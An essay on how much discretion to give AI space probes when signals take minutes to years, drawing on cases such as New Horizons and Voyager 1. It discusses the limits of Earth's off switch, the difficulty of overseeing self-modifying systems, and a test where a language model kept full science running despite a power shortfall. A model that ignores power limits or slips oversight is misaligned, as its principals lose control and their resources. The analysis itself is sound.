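# Autonomy and delegated decision-making for AI systems under long communication delays

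## What a delay of years does to command and feedback

Radio signals between a spacecraft and Earth travel at the speed of light. The delay is negligible near Earth, but at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, sending a question and receiving the answer would take 8.6 years. An AI system there would have to settle most matters before anyone could advise it, and its makers would learn what it had done more than four years after it acted. The question of how much to delegate to such a system arose early. In the 1970s, the British Interplanetary Society drew up Project Daedalus, the first serious design for an interstellar vehicle. Its engineers assumed the vehicle would repair itself and operate without help from Earth, according to Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019).

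No AI system or other machine has yet operated under a communication delay of years. The longest round-trip delay so far is two days, for Voyager 1, a probe NASA launched in 1977. Any conclusions about delays of years are therefore based on theory or extrapolated from shorter delays.

### The terms

The *agent* is the person or AI system that makes a decision. The *principal* is the person or body the agent decides for, such as the agency or government that sent a space probe. The *round-trip delay* is the time between sending a question or report and receiving the reply. The *decision window* is the time within which the agent must choose for the choice to have any effect.

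*Discretion* is the range of choices an agent may make without asking. The *mandate* sets out the limits of that discretion in writing: what the agent may do, what it may not do, what it must leave to the principal, and when the mandate expires. A mandate might let a probe choose what to photograph, forbid it to land anywhere, reserve for Earth any decision to leave the system, and expire after twenty years. A *stale instruction* is an order based on information that is out of date by the time the agent carries it out.

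### How long the delays are

A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and about four hours to reach Neptune, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Alpha Centauri is 4.3 light years away, so a signal would take 8.6 years to go there and back, according to Paul Gilster, who writes the website *Centauri Dreams*.

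The one-way delay to Mars ranges from about 3 to about 22 minutes as the planet's distance from Earth changes. NASA's *Space Communications* gives that distance as roughly 35 million miles at the closest and 250 million at the farthest, which light travels in about 3 and 22 minutes. McBrayer, Chai and Judd also arrive at a peak of about 22 minutes in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. Space agencies often print a range of 4 to 24 minutes, which is higher than these distances imply.

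| Where the agent is | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | just over 2.5 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |

These are minimum figures. Equipment and the time people need to think add to them. Astronauts on NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon can expect total delays of up to 14 seconds (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Why Moon and Mars?*), although light travel accounts for only a few of those seconds.

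The gap between the last two rows is enormous. On 18 November 2026, as NASA had calculated, Voyager 1 became the first human-made object to get one light-day from Earth. At its present speed, it would need more than 17,000 years to get one light-year away. According to Sky at Night Magazine, NASA's antennas will no longer be able to pick up its signal by 2036, long before it could provide any experience with delays of years.

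### One exchange with Alpha Centauri

Suppose a probe in the Alpha Centauri system detects a previously unknown comet in year 0. The comet will stay within the probe's reach for three years. The probe sends the data home and requests orders on whether to spend fuel on a visit.

The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains the two clocks that the agency's flight controllers keep. One shows when something happens at the spacecraft, and the other shows when the news reaches Earth. For Mars the two differ by minutes. Here they differ by 4.3 years, so the principal reads about the comet in year 4.3, when it has already been out of reach for more than a year. If the principal decides on the same day, the order arrives in year 8.6. It is then based on data 8.6 years old, even though that data was the latest available on Earth when the principal decided. If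 the probe acts at once, the result reaches Earth in year 12.9, and an order that uses that result arrives in year 17.2.

When communication takes years, asking for guidance is the first thing that stops working. The window for the comet was three years, but the answer took 8.6 years. The request did no harm, but the answer came too late to inform the decision.

The delay also affects orders, though this is easier to overlook. Any order from Earth is based on information about the probe's surroundings that is at least 8.6 years old when the order arrives, because the report took 4.3 years to reach Earth and the order takes another 4.3 to reach the probe. Some orders still work well, such as an instruction to study one star before another, which is unlikely to become outdated in a decade. But if an order does become outdated, Earth can't cancel it before it arrives, because no signal can overtake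 an earlier one. Suppose the principal sends an order in year 4.3, and a new report in year 5 shows that it was a mistake. A cancellation sent immediately arrives in year 9.3, about eight months after the order, and until then the probe carries out an order that its principal already knows is wrong.

The same delay applies to an order to stop, with worse consequences. If the probe starts doing something its mandate forbids in year 0, Earth finds out in year 4.3 and the order to stop takes effect in year 8.6. An off switch on Earth can limit such conduct to 8.6 years but cannot prevent it. By contrast, in the off-switch game, a formal model of a machine that may let a human shut it down, the human answers before the machine acts.

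Long delays also slow learning from results. Engineers who repair a distant machine usually work in steps and generally wait to see whether one command has worked before sending the next, as Greenwood (2026) reports of the Voyager team in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*. Repair time therefore grows with the number of steps multiplied by the round-trip delay. In November 2023 a failed chip corrupted about 3% of the memory in one of Voyager 1's computers. Engineers moved the affected code to undamaged memory and had readable data again on 20 April 2024, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). An exchange of messages took about 45 hours at the time, so those five months allowed time for about eighty exchanges. With Alpha Centauri, eighty exchanges would take nearly 700 years, and even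 a ten-step repair would take 86 years.

### Late orders, late news and a thin link

People tend to use "delay" as a single name for three problems that need different remedies. Instructions arrive late, knowledge of outcomes arrives late, and the link has too little bandwidth to carry the evidence.

When instructions arrive late, the agent must choose without guidance. The usual remedy is to send the guidance ahead. ESA's *Adventures in time and space* describes how, in routine operations, controllers transmit chains of commands that keep a spacecraft going for days or even weeks. When NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, ESA's orbiter Mars Express ran entirely on preloaded commands and its built-in ability to look after itself. This approach works only for situations the principal can foresee. For example, a principal can write commands for an undiscovered comet only in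 general terms, which leave some decisions to the agent.

Giving an agent instructions in advance does not help the principal learn outcomes sooner. Even if a probe at Alpha Centauri had flawless instructions for every event, its report of each one would take 4.3 years to reach Earth. Until then, the principal cannot tell how well the agent is doing or use the results to improve what it builds next. If a flaw ruined the first probe in year 0, a second probe launched from Earth in year 4 would carry the same flaw, because news of the failure would not yet have arrived.

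How much data a link carries per second depends on the distance, the size of the antennas and the power available at either end, as NASA explains. Engineers can raise the data rate with larger antennas and more power, but neither a faster computer nor a more powerful radio would shorten the delay, as ESA notes. The Voyagers send 160 bits per second, according to GB News' *Voyager spacecraft on verge of passing major space milestone*. That is less than two megabytes a day, about the size of one ordinary phone photograph. An AI system that made thousands of judgements a day could send its conclusions over such a link but little of the evidence for them, so it would have to choose which evidence its principal saw.

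Engineers can lose measurements of a spacecraft's condition even when the communication delay stays the same, as happened with Voyager 1 in November 2026. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the mission team learned on 14 November that science and engineering data had stopped. The carrier signal, the radio wave onto which the spacecraft normally loads its data, kept arriving, and engineers used it with trajectory calculations to confirm the light-day milestone. On 27 November NASA was still diagnosing the problem, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026).

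Communication can also be interrupted on a predictable schedule. Roughly every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the link. McBrayer and colleagues expect every crewed Mars mission to go through one such disruption, lasting two to three weeks. During these periods, operators typically put robotic craft into a planned *safe mode*, in which the craft stop their tasks, protect themselves and wait for commands.

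### Delay against decision window

Whether a delay does any harm depends on how long the choice can wait. Write *D* for the round-trip delay, *h* for the time the principal needs to make up its mind, and *W* for the decision window. Asking is useful only if

*D* + *h* ≤ *W*.

The ratio *D*/*W* is a quick test of whether the agent can consult its principal. If it is above 1, no answer can arrive in time, however quickly the principal thinks. If it is far below 1, the agent can ask, wait, and ask again if the answer was unclear.

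Even a delay of minutes can be too long for Earth to help, as Curiosity's landing on Mars shows. The descent took seven minutes, but a signal needed almost 14 minutes to reach Earth. Help would have taken 28 minutes, as a flight engineer explained to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), which is four times as long as the descent. By the time the first signal from the top of the Martian atmosphere reached Earth, the landing had already succeeded or failed.

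Voyager 1 has a round-trip delay about a hundred times longer, but for most purposes the delay does no harm. The probe has been cruising for decades, and its problems tend to develop slowly. Its generators lose about 4 watts a year, and without savings the team would have had to switch off another science instrument as early as summer 2027. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) describes how, after months of work, engineers simultaneously replaced three devices with lower-power alternatives in early September 2026. The two-day wait for confirmation was an inconvenience, since even counting only the nine months or so left before the deadline, the ratio of delay to window was below one in a hundred.

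The window for a decision opens when the facts needed to make it become available, which may be long before the moment of action. Curiosity's engineers had years to plan the landing and write its sequence, but they could not respond from Earth to the craft's actual height and speed during the seven-minute descent. Even a very long delay does little harm to the parts of a mission that the principal can foresee.

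Design can also lengthen the time available for a decision. When Voyager 1's computers detect a problem, its fault protection puts the spacecraft into a stable condition and pauses normal work until people on Earth have had time to investigate. In October 2026 one group of thrusters went offline and the backups took over automatically. The team lost the signal for 48 hours and regained it before sending any troubleshooting commands, though the cause of the signal loss is still under investigation. A lander falling through an atmosphere has no such stable condition. A probe at Alpha Centauri might have one, but it would sit idle for 8.6 years each time it waited for an answer from Earth.

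The same reasoning applies to the voyage out. A probe that takes 40 years to reach Alpha Centauri at a steady speed travels at just under 11% of the speed of light, ignoring the time it needs to speed up and slow down. If *v* is that speed as a fraction of the speed of light, a question sent *t* years after launch gets its answer in year *t*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*), because the signal home has to cover the distance already travelled and the reply has to catch up with a moving ship. A question sent in year 10 is answered in year 12.4, more than 27 years before arrival. The last question that Earth can answer before arrival leaves the probe in year 32. Until then, the probe can ask how it should behave at its destination and get the answer in time, even though the delay has grown to years. If a question arises only once the instruments are close enough to see what is there, the probe will have to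 act without an answer.

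## Does delay by itself justify independent judgement?

Many writers on space exploration think it does. *Space AI* (2025) describes autonomy on deep-space missions as "not a convenience but a practical requirement". Grande, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061* that missions to nearby stars "clearly require true autonomy", because they would last decades and a signal would take years to make the round trip. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for exploring worlds that no spacecraft has visited, argues that the only way around slow, low-bandwidth links is for space agencies to move the authority to decide from controllers on Earth to software on board.

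None of these works sets the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises to reach its conclusion:

1. The agent must make some decisions before any reply can arrive.
2. The principal cannot foresee all of those decisions.
3. The agent's judgement will serve the principal better than any default response written in advance.
4. Therefore the principal should give the agent wide discretion.

### Testing the premises

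Curiosity's landing shows that some decisions cannot wait for Earth, but a long delay doesn't make every decision urgent. People on Earth still run Voyager 1 despite its two-day delay. Tangermann reports that they needed until June 2024 to restore normal science after the memory fault of the previous November, but the mission survived. Delay therefore supports independent judgement only for decisions that must be made before Earth can reply.

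Even for those decisions, the lack of a reply doesn't show that a machine needs judgement. Pioneer 4, an American lunar probe launched in 1959, carried no radio receiver, so nobody could send it commands in flight. It used a hydraulic timer and a light sensor that moonlight would trigger. Ono and colleagues describe such early craft as fully autonomous in execution but unable to adapt.

Many past missions support the claim that nobody can foresee everything. Ono and colleagues point out that explorers have met surprises at every newly visited world, including active volcanoes on Jupiter's moon Io and plumes on Neptune's moon Triton. Some surprises have forced engineers to change their plans. When OSIRIS-REx reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so rocky that engineers judged the planned laser navigation too risky for touching down and replaced it with an experimental method based on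 camera images. A default such as "if the ground looks unsafe, stay away" would have protected the spacecraft but prevented it from collecting a sample.

However, a principal can often prepare a good response to an event without foreseeing it. In July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer stalled because of what NASA called a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands. Nobody had predicted the flaw, but the probe could still respond because its software switches to the backup computer when a regular signal from the main one stops, whatever the reason.

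Grande and colleagues offer a better test than delay. They say a mission needs autonomy when it is very uncertain whether a plan made in advance will work, usually because the surroundings or the machine keep changing. Poor communication makes that uncertainty harder to manage but doesn't cause it.

The premise that the agent's judgement beats any default is the weakest of the three. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, give a formal reason for doubt. They borrow a measure of an agent's general ability, which in simplified form is

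Π = Σ *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *V*(*μ*, *g*).

Here *μ* is an environment, *g* is a goal, *V* is how well the agent can expect to achieve that goal there, and *ν* and *γ* are weights for the environments and goals that matter. For a simple probe that relies on pre-trained image recognition, Hein and Baxter assume that *V* is close to zero wherever the surroundings don't resemble the training data. The probe's ability Π then falls towards zero as its destination becomes less like the solar system. They didn't measure this decline, and the general-purpose AI models built since 2018 cope with a much wider range of situations. Still, there is a tension in the argument, because the less anyone can foresee about the destination, the less they can test the agent's judgement on situations like those it will meet there.

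Experience on Mars gives a milder version of the same warning. Rovers can do most ordinary driving by themselves, but when Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, people on Earth spent 39 Martian days working out how to free it. Ono and colleagues want future craft to manage such recoveries alone, but conclude that onboard software cannot yet do so.

Even if all three premises were true, "wide discretion" would not follow. Good judgement about fuel is weak evidence that the same agent should decide whether to land. The principal has to compare the agent's judgement with a default for each kind of decision, and also consider how bad the worst mistake would be. An agent that chooses better than the default on average may still not be the right one to trust if a rare error would do permanent harm.

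### The Autonomy Necessity Score

One recent attempt to measure how much autonomy a mission needs makes the gap in the argument easy to see. De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, propose an Autonomy Necessity Score (ANS):

ANS(*τ*) = min(1, log₁₀(*τ* + 1) / 5),

where *τ* is the round-trip delay in seconds. The score runs from 0, where Earth can supervise everything, to 1, where the machine is on its own. Because it uses a logarithm, each tenfold increase in a long delay adds about 0.2. A satellite in low Earth orbit, with a delay of one second, scores 0.060. Mars, at 840 seconds, scores 0.585. A swarm of small probes near Jupiter scores 0.743, and a group of buoys on Saturn's moon Titan, at 9,521 seconds, scores 0.796.

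The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *τ* + 1 equals 100,000, which is a delay of just under 28 hours. A one-day delay scores 0.987 and the 8.6-year round-trip delay to Alpha Centauri scores 1, so the scale barely distinguishes a day from most of a decade. De Curtò and colleagues calibrated it for their own missions, all within the solar system. But a probe that took 40 years to get to Alpha Centauri would reach the maximum score in its first week and stay there, although Earth could still answer questions sent as late as year 32 by the time the probe arrived.

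The larger problem is that the score ignores how quickly critical events unfold, and removing the ceiling would not fix that. In their introduction, de Curtò and colleagues describe the score as derived from the ratio of the delay to the timescale of critical events, which would be close to *D*/*W*, the ratio of delay to decision window. But their formula contains only the delay, although they plot missions by both quantities in a separate chart. A Mars landing and a set of navigation satellites in orbit around Mars therefore both score 0.585, even though the landing is over in seven minutes.

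The table shows that the score and the ratio can be far apart. The tracking filter in the first row is software on a satellite that estimates the path of a very fast aircraft 20 times a second. The other windows come from examples already described.

| Decision | Round-trip delay | ANS | Decision window | *D*/*W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next update of the tracking filter | 1 second | 0.060 | 0.05 seconds | 20 |
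| Steering during a Mars landing | 14 minutes | 0.585 | 7 minutes | 2 |
| Saving power on Voyager 1 | 48 hours | 1 | about 9 months | under 0.01 |
| Visiting a comet at Alpha Centauri | 8.6 years | 1 | 3 years | 2.9 |

The tracking filter has the lowest score, even though help from the ground would come latest for it relative to the need. Voyager 1 has the highest possible score, even though its engineers had time for more than a hundred exchanges.

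The formula also has no term for the stakes of a decision or for how far the principal can trust the agent. A probe choosing which star to photograph and a probe choosing whether to land on a planet with life would both score 1. An AI system that had failed every test before launch would also score the same as one that had passed them all.

De Curtò and colleagues describe the score as the "minimum autonomy forced upon a system by physics", as opposed to autonomy that operators choose. It may serve well as a guide to how much computing power to put on board and how much to spend on the radio link. But it measures how much a machine must do without timely help, and the principal still has to decide which choices the machine may make. No reply could ever reach Pioneer 4, for example, so its delay was in effect infinite and its score would be 1, yet its makers granted it no discretion at all.

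### What else a principal could do

The argument from delay is a comparison between the agent's judgement and a default, and it depends on the assumption that the mission must go ahead as planned. A principal has other options, though each has drawbacks.

The usual alternative to independent judgement is to have the machine stop and wait. Hein and Baxter say that today's probes do this when they meet something new, but that it "would not be an option" for a probe at Alpha Centauri. That is too strong as a general rule, because a probe in a stable orbit with decades of power could wait 8.6 years for an answer if the question was important enough. But they are right about a probe that is still arriving. It must brake at the correct moment or fly straight through the system, so waiting could lose the mission. A probe that waits may also need more than one answer. The New Horizons team needed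 three round trips of signals to bring their probe back from safe mode.

A narrower mission would need less judgement. Hein and Baxter distinguish an "Explorer" probe, which carries out a science programme defined before launch in a system that telescopes have already studied, from a "Philosopher" probe, which forms and tests its own hypotheses. A principal that distrusts the agent can send an Explorer. But an Explorer may be unable to follow up its best discovery. Cassini found a plume rising from Saturn's moon Enceladus, probably from an ocean that could support life, and flew through it several times. Its instruments could identify only small molecules, because when scientists set the mission's goals, nobody had good reason to look for signs of life there.

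On Mars, NASA dealt with this problem by sending a series of missions, 22 so far, with the early ones scouting for the later ones. Ono and colleagues reject that approach for the outer solar system. A flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so a campaign like the one on Mars would take centuries, and they doubt that public support would last. A probe to Alpha Centauri might take 40 years to arrive and its report another 4.3 years to reach Earth. Even if each new probe left on the day the previous report came in, the third report would arrive about 133 years after the first launch. Scouting would be slow, but a principal might reasonably prefer to wait that long if a mistake by the agent could be grave enough.

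Stationing people nearby works well over short distances. An astronaut orbiting Mars could answer a rover on the surface in a fraction of a second. Grande and colleagues expect human exploration to remain rare until about 2061, with the Moon and perhaps Mars as the only likely exceptions. They estimate that a lunar base would need 31 kilograms of oxygen, food and water per person per day. Without recycling, a 40-year voyage would need about 450 tonnes per person at that rate, although most of this is washing water, which a crew could reuse. Even if a crew could make the trip, they would be 4.3 light years from the principal on Earth. Replacing an AI agent with human ones may be an improvement, but the principal would still have to decide how much discretion to give them.

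The last option is not to send the system. Ono and colleagues call highly adaptive spacecraft a prerequisite "if humanity wants to extend the reach of exploration" to the most distant targets. Extending that reach is a choice, so the principal can postpone a mission that needs an agent nobody can yet trust. Postponing means forgoing knowledge, and perhaps a chance that won't return, such as the chance to study an object that passes through the solar system only once. But telescopes can keep studying a star in the meantime, and the principal can still launch later. After launch, the principal cannot quickly take back a mandate that turns out to be too broad.

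### A flyby with one chance to observe

New Horizons passed Pluto on 14 July 2015, when a signal took 8 hours and 49 minutes to travel to Earth and back. The probe could not slow down or come back. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, describes how her team prepared for a fault that left no time to consult Earth. They estimated that recovering from an unfamiliar fault in ordinary safe mode would take about four days, so for the critical period they used a special "encounter mode", which would return the probe to its prepared sequence of observations after a fault. According to The Space Review, the probe would switch to its backup computer and signal Earth for help while continuing to carry out commands. The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* adds that it could rejoin the sequence in about seven minutes. The team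 had planned every top-priority observation twice, far enough apart that a restart during the first would not disrupt the second.

On 4 July, the probe's main computer stalled while trying to compress data and store the flyby commands at the same time. The backup took over and the probe stopped its programme. The team needed three exchanges with the probe to recover it, which took more than 26 hours in signal travel alone. The most valuable part of the flyby lasted only 22 hours, so the probe would have missed it if it had gone into ordinary safe mode at closest approach and waited for help. Because the fault came early, Bowman reports, the team lost just under three days of less valuable observations and started the nine-day flyby sequence on time.

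The delay did rule out waiting, which is consistent with the argument from delay. But the team responded by writing a better fixed program rather than giving the probe wide discretion. They started more than seven years ahead, built 20 versions of the main sequence and rehearsed it twice in flight.

That solution would be harder to copy at Alpha Centauri. After astronomers found two more moons of Pluto in 2011 and 2012, the team worried that dust might destroy the probe. They prepared an alternative sequence that would turn the antenna forwards for four hours as a shield. People on Earth chose between the two sequences on 2 July, twelve days before the flyby, using images the probe had just sent back. A probe 4.3 light years away would have to make that choice itself. Its mandate could still leave it little discretion by limiting it to the two sequences and stating what evidence of dust should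 trigger the shield.

A surprise would strengthen the case for more freedom. Ono and colleagues imagine a probe that spots a short-lived plume on Triton, confirms it with further observations, calculates a new course and checks that course against its safety rules. A probe following a fixed program would fly past the plume. At worst, a bad choice would likely waste fuel and lose observations, which a principal might well accept. However, Grande and colleagues warn that reacting to the unexpected can damage a mission's main goals, as happened on the European probe Giotto. A sensible mandate for a flyby might therefore let the agent pursue surprises only with time and fuel that the required observations don't need.

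### A fault in the power supply

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had been studying Mars for four times as long as planned when it stopped communicating in November 2006. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* traces the loss to a computer error made five months earlier. A NASA official quoted by SpaceNews said new software from Earth had overwritten two memory addresses. After a routine command to adjust its solar panels, the spacecraft drove them against a mechanical stop and went into safe mode. It turned so that one battery faced the Sun. That battery overheated, and both were probably empty within 11 hours. The antenna was pointing the wrong way, so controllers never learned what was happening.

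Delay did not cause this loss, since 11 hours is enough for 15 exchanges with Earth even when Mars is at its farthest. The spacecraft failed because the link was down and its default safety response did not check whether the new position would overheat anything. Safe mode protects only against problems its designers knew could occur. An agent that noticed the rising temperature and turned away from the Sun would have done better.

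If a fault drained a probe's batteries within hours at Alpha Centauri, nobody on Earth could help in time, even over a perfect link. The case for letting the agent act is strong here, because the decision is urgent, a mistake would mainly harm the probe itself, and the agent can undo many of the possible remedies, such as turning off an instrument. But the incident doesn't prove that judgement beats every default. The review board sought more careful defaults, recommending that engineers check the emergency modes of other spacecraft for the risk of overheating. Judgement can also fail. In a test by de Curtò and colleagues, one language model repeatedly chose to continue full science during a 10% power shortfall. A principal could reasonably give the agent broad discretion over repairs while fixing a minimum power reserve that it may not touch.

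### Landing where there may be life

A probe orbiting a planet at Alpha Centauri might detect gases that living things could have produced. A lander could determine whether they did, but it could also carry microbes from Earth to a world where they might spread. Hein and Baxter expect even their most independent science probe to work within limits such as planetary protection, the practice of not contaminating other worlds.

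The delay is 8.6 years, but the decision window is long because a report on the planet's atmosphere will hardly be out of date when the answer arrives. If the probe can survive that long in orbit, *D*/*W* is below 1 and the principal can decide for itself, even though the Autonomy Necessity Score is 1.

The choice is harder if the probe will run out of power before any reply can reach it. The agent must then choose alone, and there is a serious argument for landing. Ono and colleagues point out that finding no signs of life in Enceladus's plume would not show that the ocean below is lifeless. Only going there could do that. An agent told to land only on lifeless worlds might therefore never be able to confirm from orbit that it is allowed to land. If it stays in orbit, the principal may never learn whether there is life below, even after a mission that took more than 40 years.

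Even so, urgency alone doesn't justify leaving this decision to the agent. Staying in orbit is an easy default to set before launch, and at worst it loses an opportunity. Landing could do irreparable damage to another living world, and the principal would learn of it 4.3 years later. The principal can decide before launch how much risk is acceptable, and if it thinks the knowledge is worth the risk, it can authorise the landing then and state how clean the lander must be.

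## Fixed programs, on-board planners and systems that learn

A mandate limits what an agent may do, but engineers still have to build a machine that can work within those limits. They can specify every action before launch, or build a system that decides for itself what to do. Most designs fall somewhere in between, and the clearest way to compare them is by what the engineers decide before launch.

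### Five grades of adaptiveness

| Grade | What the makers settle before departure | What they leave to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Timed command sequence | Every action and its time | Nothing |
| If-then rules | The conditions to check for and the response to each | Detecting which conditions hold |
| Planner | Goals, constraints and a model of what each action does | Which actions to take, and in what order |
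| Method-revising system | Goals, and the test of whether a change is an improvement | How to pursue the goals, including its own rules and software |
| Goal-setting system | A general purpose and the limits on pursuing it | Which goals to pursue, and how |

Timed sequences and if-then rules are *fixed programs*, in which people write out the behaviour in advance, including its branches. Planners, method-revising systems and goal-setting systems are *adaptive systems*, which form or change their plans or methods in response to what they find. One spacecraft can combine several grades of autonomy. New Horizons flew past Pluto on a timed sequence, with an if-then rule to switch computers if the main one stalled.

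A system's grade is separate from its discretion. A principal could launch a system capable of setting its own goals but authorize it to choose only where the camera points.

Suppose a probe orbits a planet at Alpha Centauri and photographs one of its moons twice. Between the two passes, dark patches on the surface have moved several kilometres. Nobody on Earth expected this, and the patches will fade within ten weeks.

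A probe running a timed sequence carries on as before. If its schedule includes more pictures of the same ground, people on Earth will see 4.3 years later that the patches moved. If not, they may never find out what the patches were.

An if-then rule could do better, even though nobody foresaw the patches. Engineers might write "if two images of the same ground differ by more than 5%, take ten more", which applies whatever caused the change. But the response is fixed, so the probe takes ten more images without using its heat sensor, which might have distinguished frost from dust. It also takes ten more images when the change is only a moving shadow.

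A planner could postpone some routine mapping, bring the next pass forward and use the heat sensor, all within its fuel and memory limits. It would do so only if its goals gave some value to observing surface changes. If they rewarded only complete maps, the planner would not schedule another look at the patches.

A system that can revise its own methods might discover that its image software had been mislabelling the patches as shadows. It could write a new version that compares only pictures taken with the sun at the same angle, then use it to search older images. But a flaw in the new software would affect every later result that depends on it, and people on Earth would have to detect the flaw from the few records the link can carry.

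A goal-setting system might rank the moon above the planet it came to study and use its remaining fuel to stay near the moon. It could make the mission's greatest discovery or lose the survey that justified the launch, and its principal would learn of the choice 4.3 years later.

### Where "pre-programmed" stops being a clear term

Engineers often contrast pre-programmed spacecraft with ones that use AI. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (2026), for example, describes pre-programmed sequences as a limit on adaptability and proposes language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to overcome it. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. If engineers freeze the weights before launch and switch off random sampling, the model is also fixed, in the sense that the same input should always produce the same output.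 But the input includes the model's earlier observations and notes, so its behaviour can change with experience without any change to the weights.

*GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A language model flew a simulated spacecraft in a spaceflight game, trying to get close to one craft while avoiding another that guarded it. The model's weights never changed. Between batches of flights, a more powerful model studied the records and edited an initially empty "playbook" of plain-language rules, such as breaking off the pursuit when the guard closes in. Against a guard that blocked the way, the best version of the playbook brought the spacecraft to within 89 metres of its target on average, compared with 292 metres without a playbook. The average closest distance to the guard also grew, from 8 metres to 31.

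By the definitions in the table, this is a method-revising system, although the network that does the flying is fixed. A similar system can run without outside help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran on a single graphics card with no internet connection. It played the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. The agent tried short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

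Taken strictly, the term "pre-programmed" can apply to an AI that rewrites its own code as well as to a timer, so it doesn't distinguish between them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that one unchanging program could simulate a self-modifying system through all its rewrites, provided that the outside resources the system uses are fixed.

A more useful question is which parts of the system can change after launch: the plans, notes, software, weights or goals. The answer affects what engineers can test beforehand. If the weights are frozen, they can test the exact network that will fly, but not with the notes it will have written after ten years at another star.

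### Four kinds of probe

Hein and Baxter classify interstellar probes by mission. Even their Explorer, which has a fixed science programme, has to correct its course, deal with faults and enter orbit in a double-star system without help. It must also release smaller probes and decide which gets priority on the link to Earth. It can manufacture spare parts, but only from designs it brought along.

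The Philosopher probe chooses its own research and may also build smaller probes, or copies of itself, from local materials. If it copies itself, every copy must keep the limits that Hein and Baxter set for the original, such as planetary protection.

The Founder prepares a place for humans to live. It has to choose a site, mine materials, design a habitat and check that the design is safe. In some versions it alters a whole planet, or grows the first settlers from embryos and raises them. Hein and Baxter's definition of the Founder includes no equivalent of planetary protection, although they assume that it succeeds only if it meets strict safety conditions. A complete ban on introducing life from Earth would prevent a Founder from doing most of its job. The principal would therefore have to decide before launch whether the probe may change a world at all, and what evidence it would need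 that the world is lifeless.

The Ambassador handles first contact with another intelligence. Its options include watching, sending a message, withdrawing and destroying itself. Hein and Baxter propose that it should not harm the other culture or put humanity at risk, for instance by revealing where Earth is. They suggest that people publicly debate and agree on a protocol before such a probe leaves. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* is optimistic that language models could hold such conversations in real time. By contrast, Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (2023) that AI cannot support an encounter with living aliens because it doesn't reason about values as humans do. His example is that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

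These types are not ranked by how adaptive they are. A Founder could ruin a living planet while following a goal that its makers fixed in every detail, whereas a Philosopher that chose all its own research but only took photographs could do far less harm. The principal therefore has to consider what a probe can physically do as well as how freely it can think.

### Does an Explorer's ability fall to zero?

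Hein and Baxter's formal case for going beyond the Explorer uses their measure of general ability, Π. Write *ν* for the mix of environments at the destination and *ν*ₛ for the mix in the solar system. A similarity function, sim, equals 1 when the two mixes are identical and is lower when they differ. Their claim is that

Π(Explorer) → 0 as sim(*ν*, *ν*ₛ) → 0.

The formula restates the paper's assumption that an Explorer achieves almost nothing in surroundings unlike its training data, so it isn't an independent finding. If an agent scores close to zero in unfamiliar places, its total must also fall close to zero as all places become unfamiliar.

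A simplified version makes this easier to see. Suppose a share *w* of what the probe meets is familiar and the rest is not. Let *V*₁ be its performance in familiar surroundings and *V*₂ its performance in unfamiliar ones. Then

Π = *wV*₁ + (1 − *w*)*V*₂.

If a probe has a *V*₁ of 0.9 and its destination is only 10% familiar, Π is 0.09 when *V*₂ is 0, as Hein and Baxter assume, and 0.45 when *V*₂ is 0.4. With the same *V*₂ of 0.4, Π would still be 0.4 at a destination where nothing was familiar. When so little is familiar, Π depends mostly on *V*₂, which has to be estimated from evidence.

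Two environments can also be similar in some ways and different in others. A planet at Alpha Centauri might have minerals that no geologist has seen, but gravity works the same way there, so an Explorer could navigate well and still misidentify rocks.

General-purpose language models now provide some evidence about *V*₂. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on the unfamiliar games and needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Systems trained in advance therefore do not always perform close to zero in new surroundings, though that may still be a fair assumption for the narrow image-recognition software that Hein and Baxter had in mind in 2018.

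The games are a much easier test than another star system would be. Their designers built them from basic concepts that people share, and confirmed that humans can solve every one. A wrong move in a game also does little harm, while a lander may be unable to undo one. Given these results, it is unreasonable to set *V*₂ at zero for a modern model, but we can't infer its value at Alpha Centauri from them.

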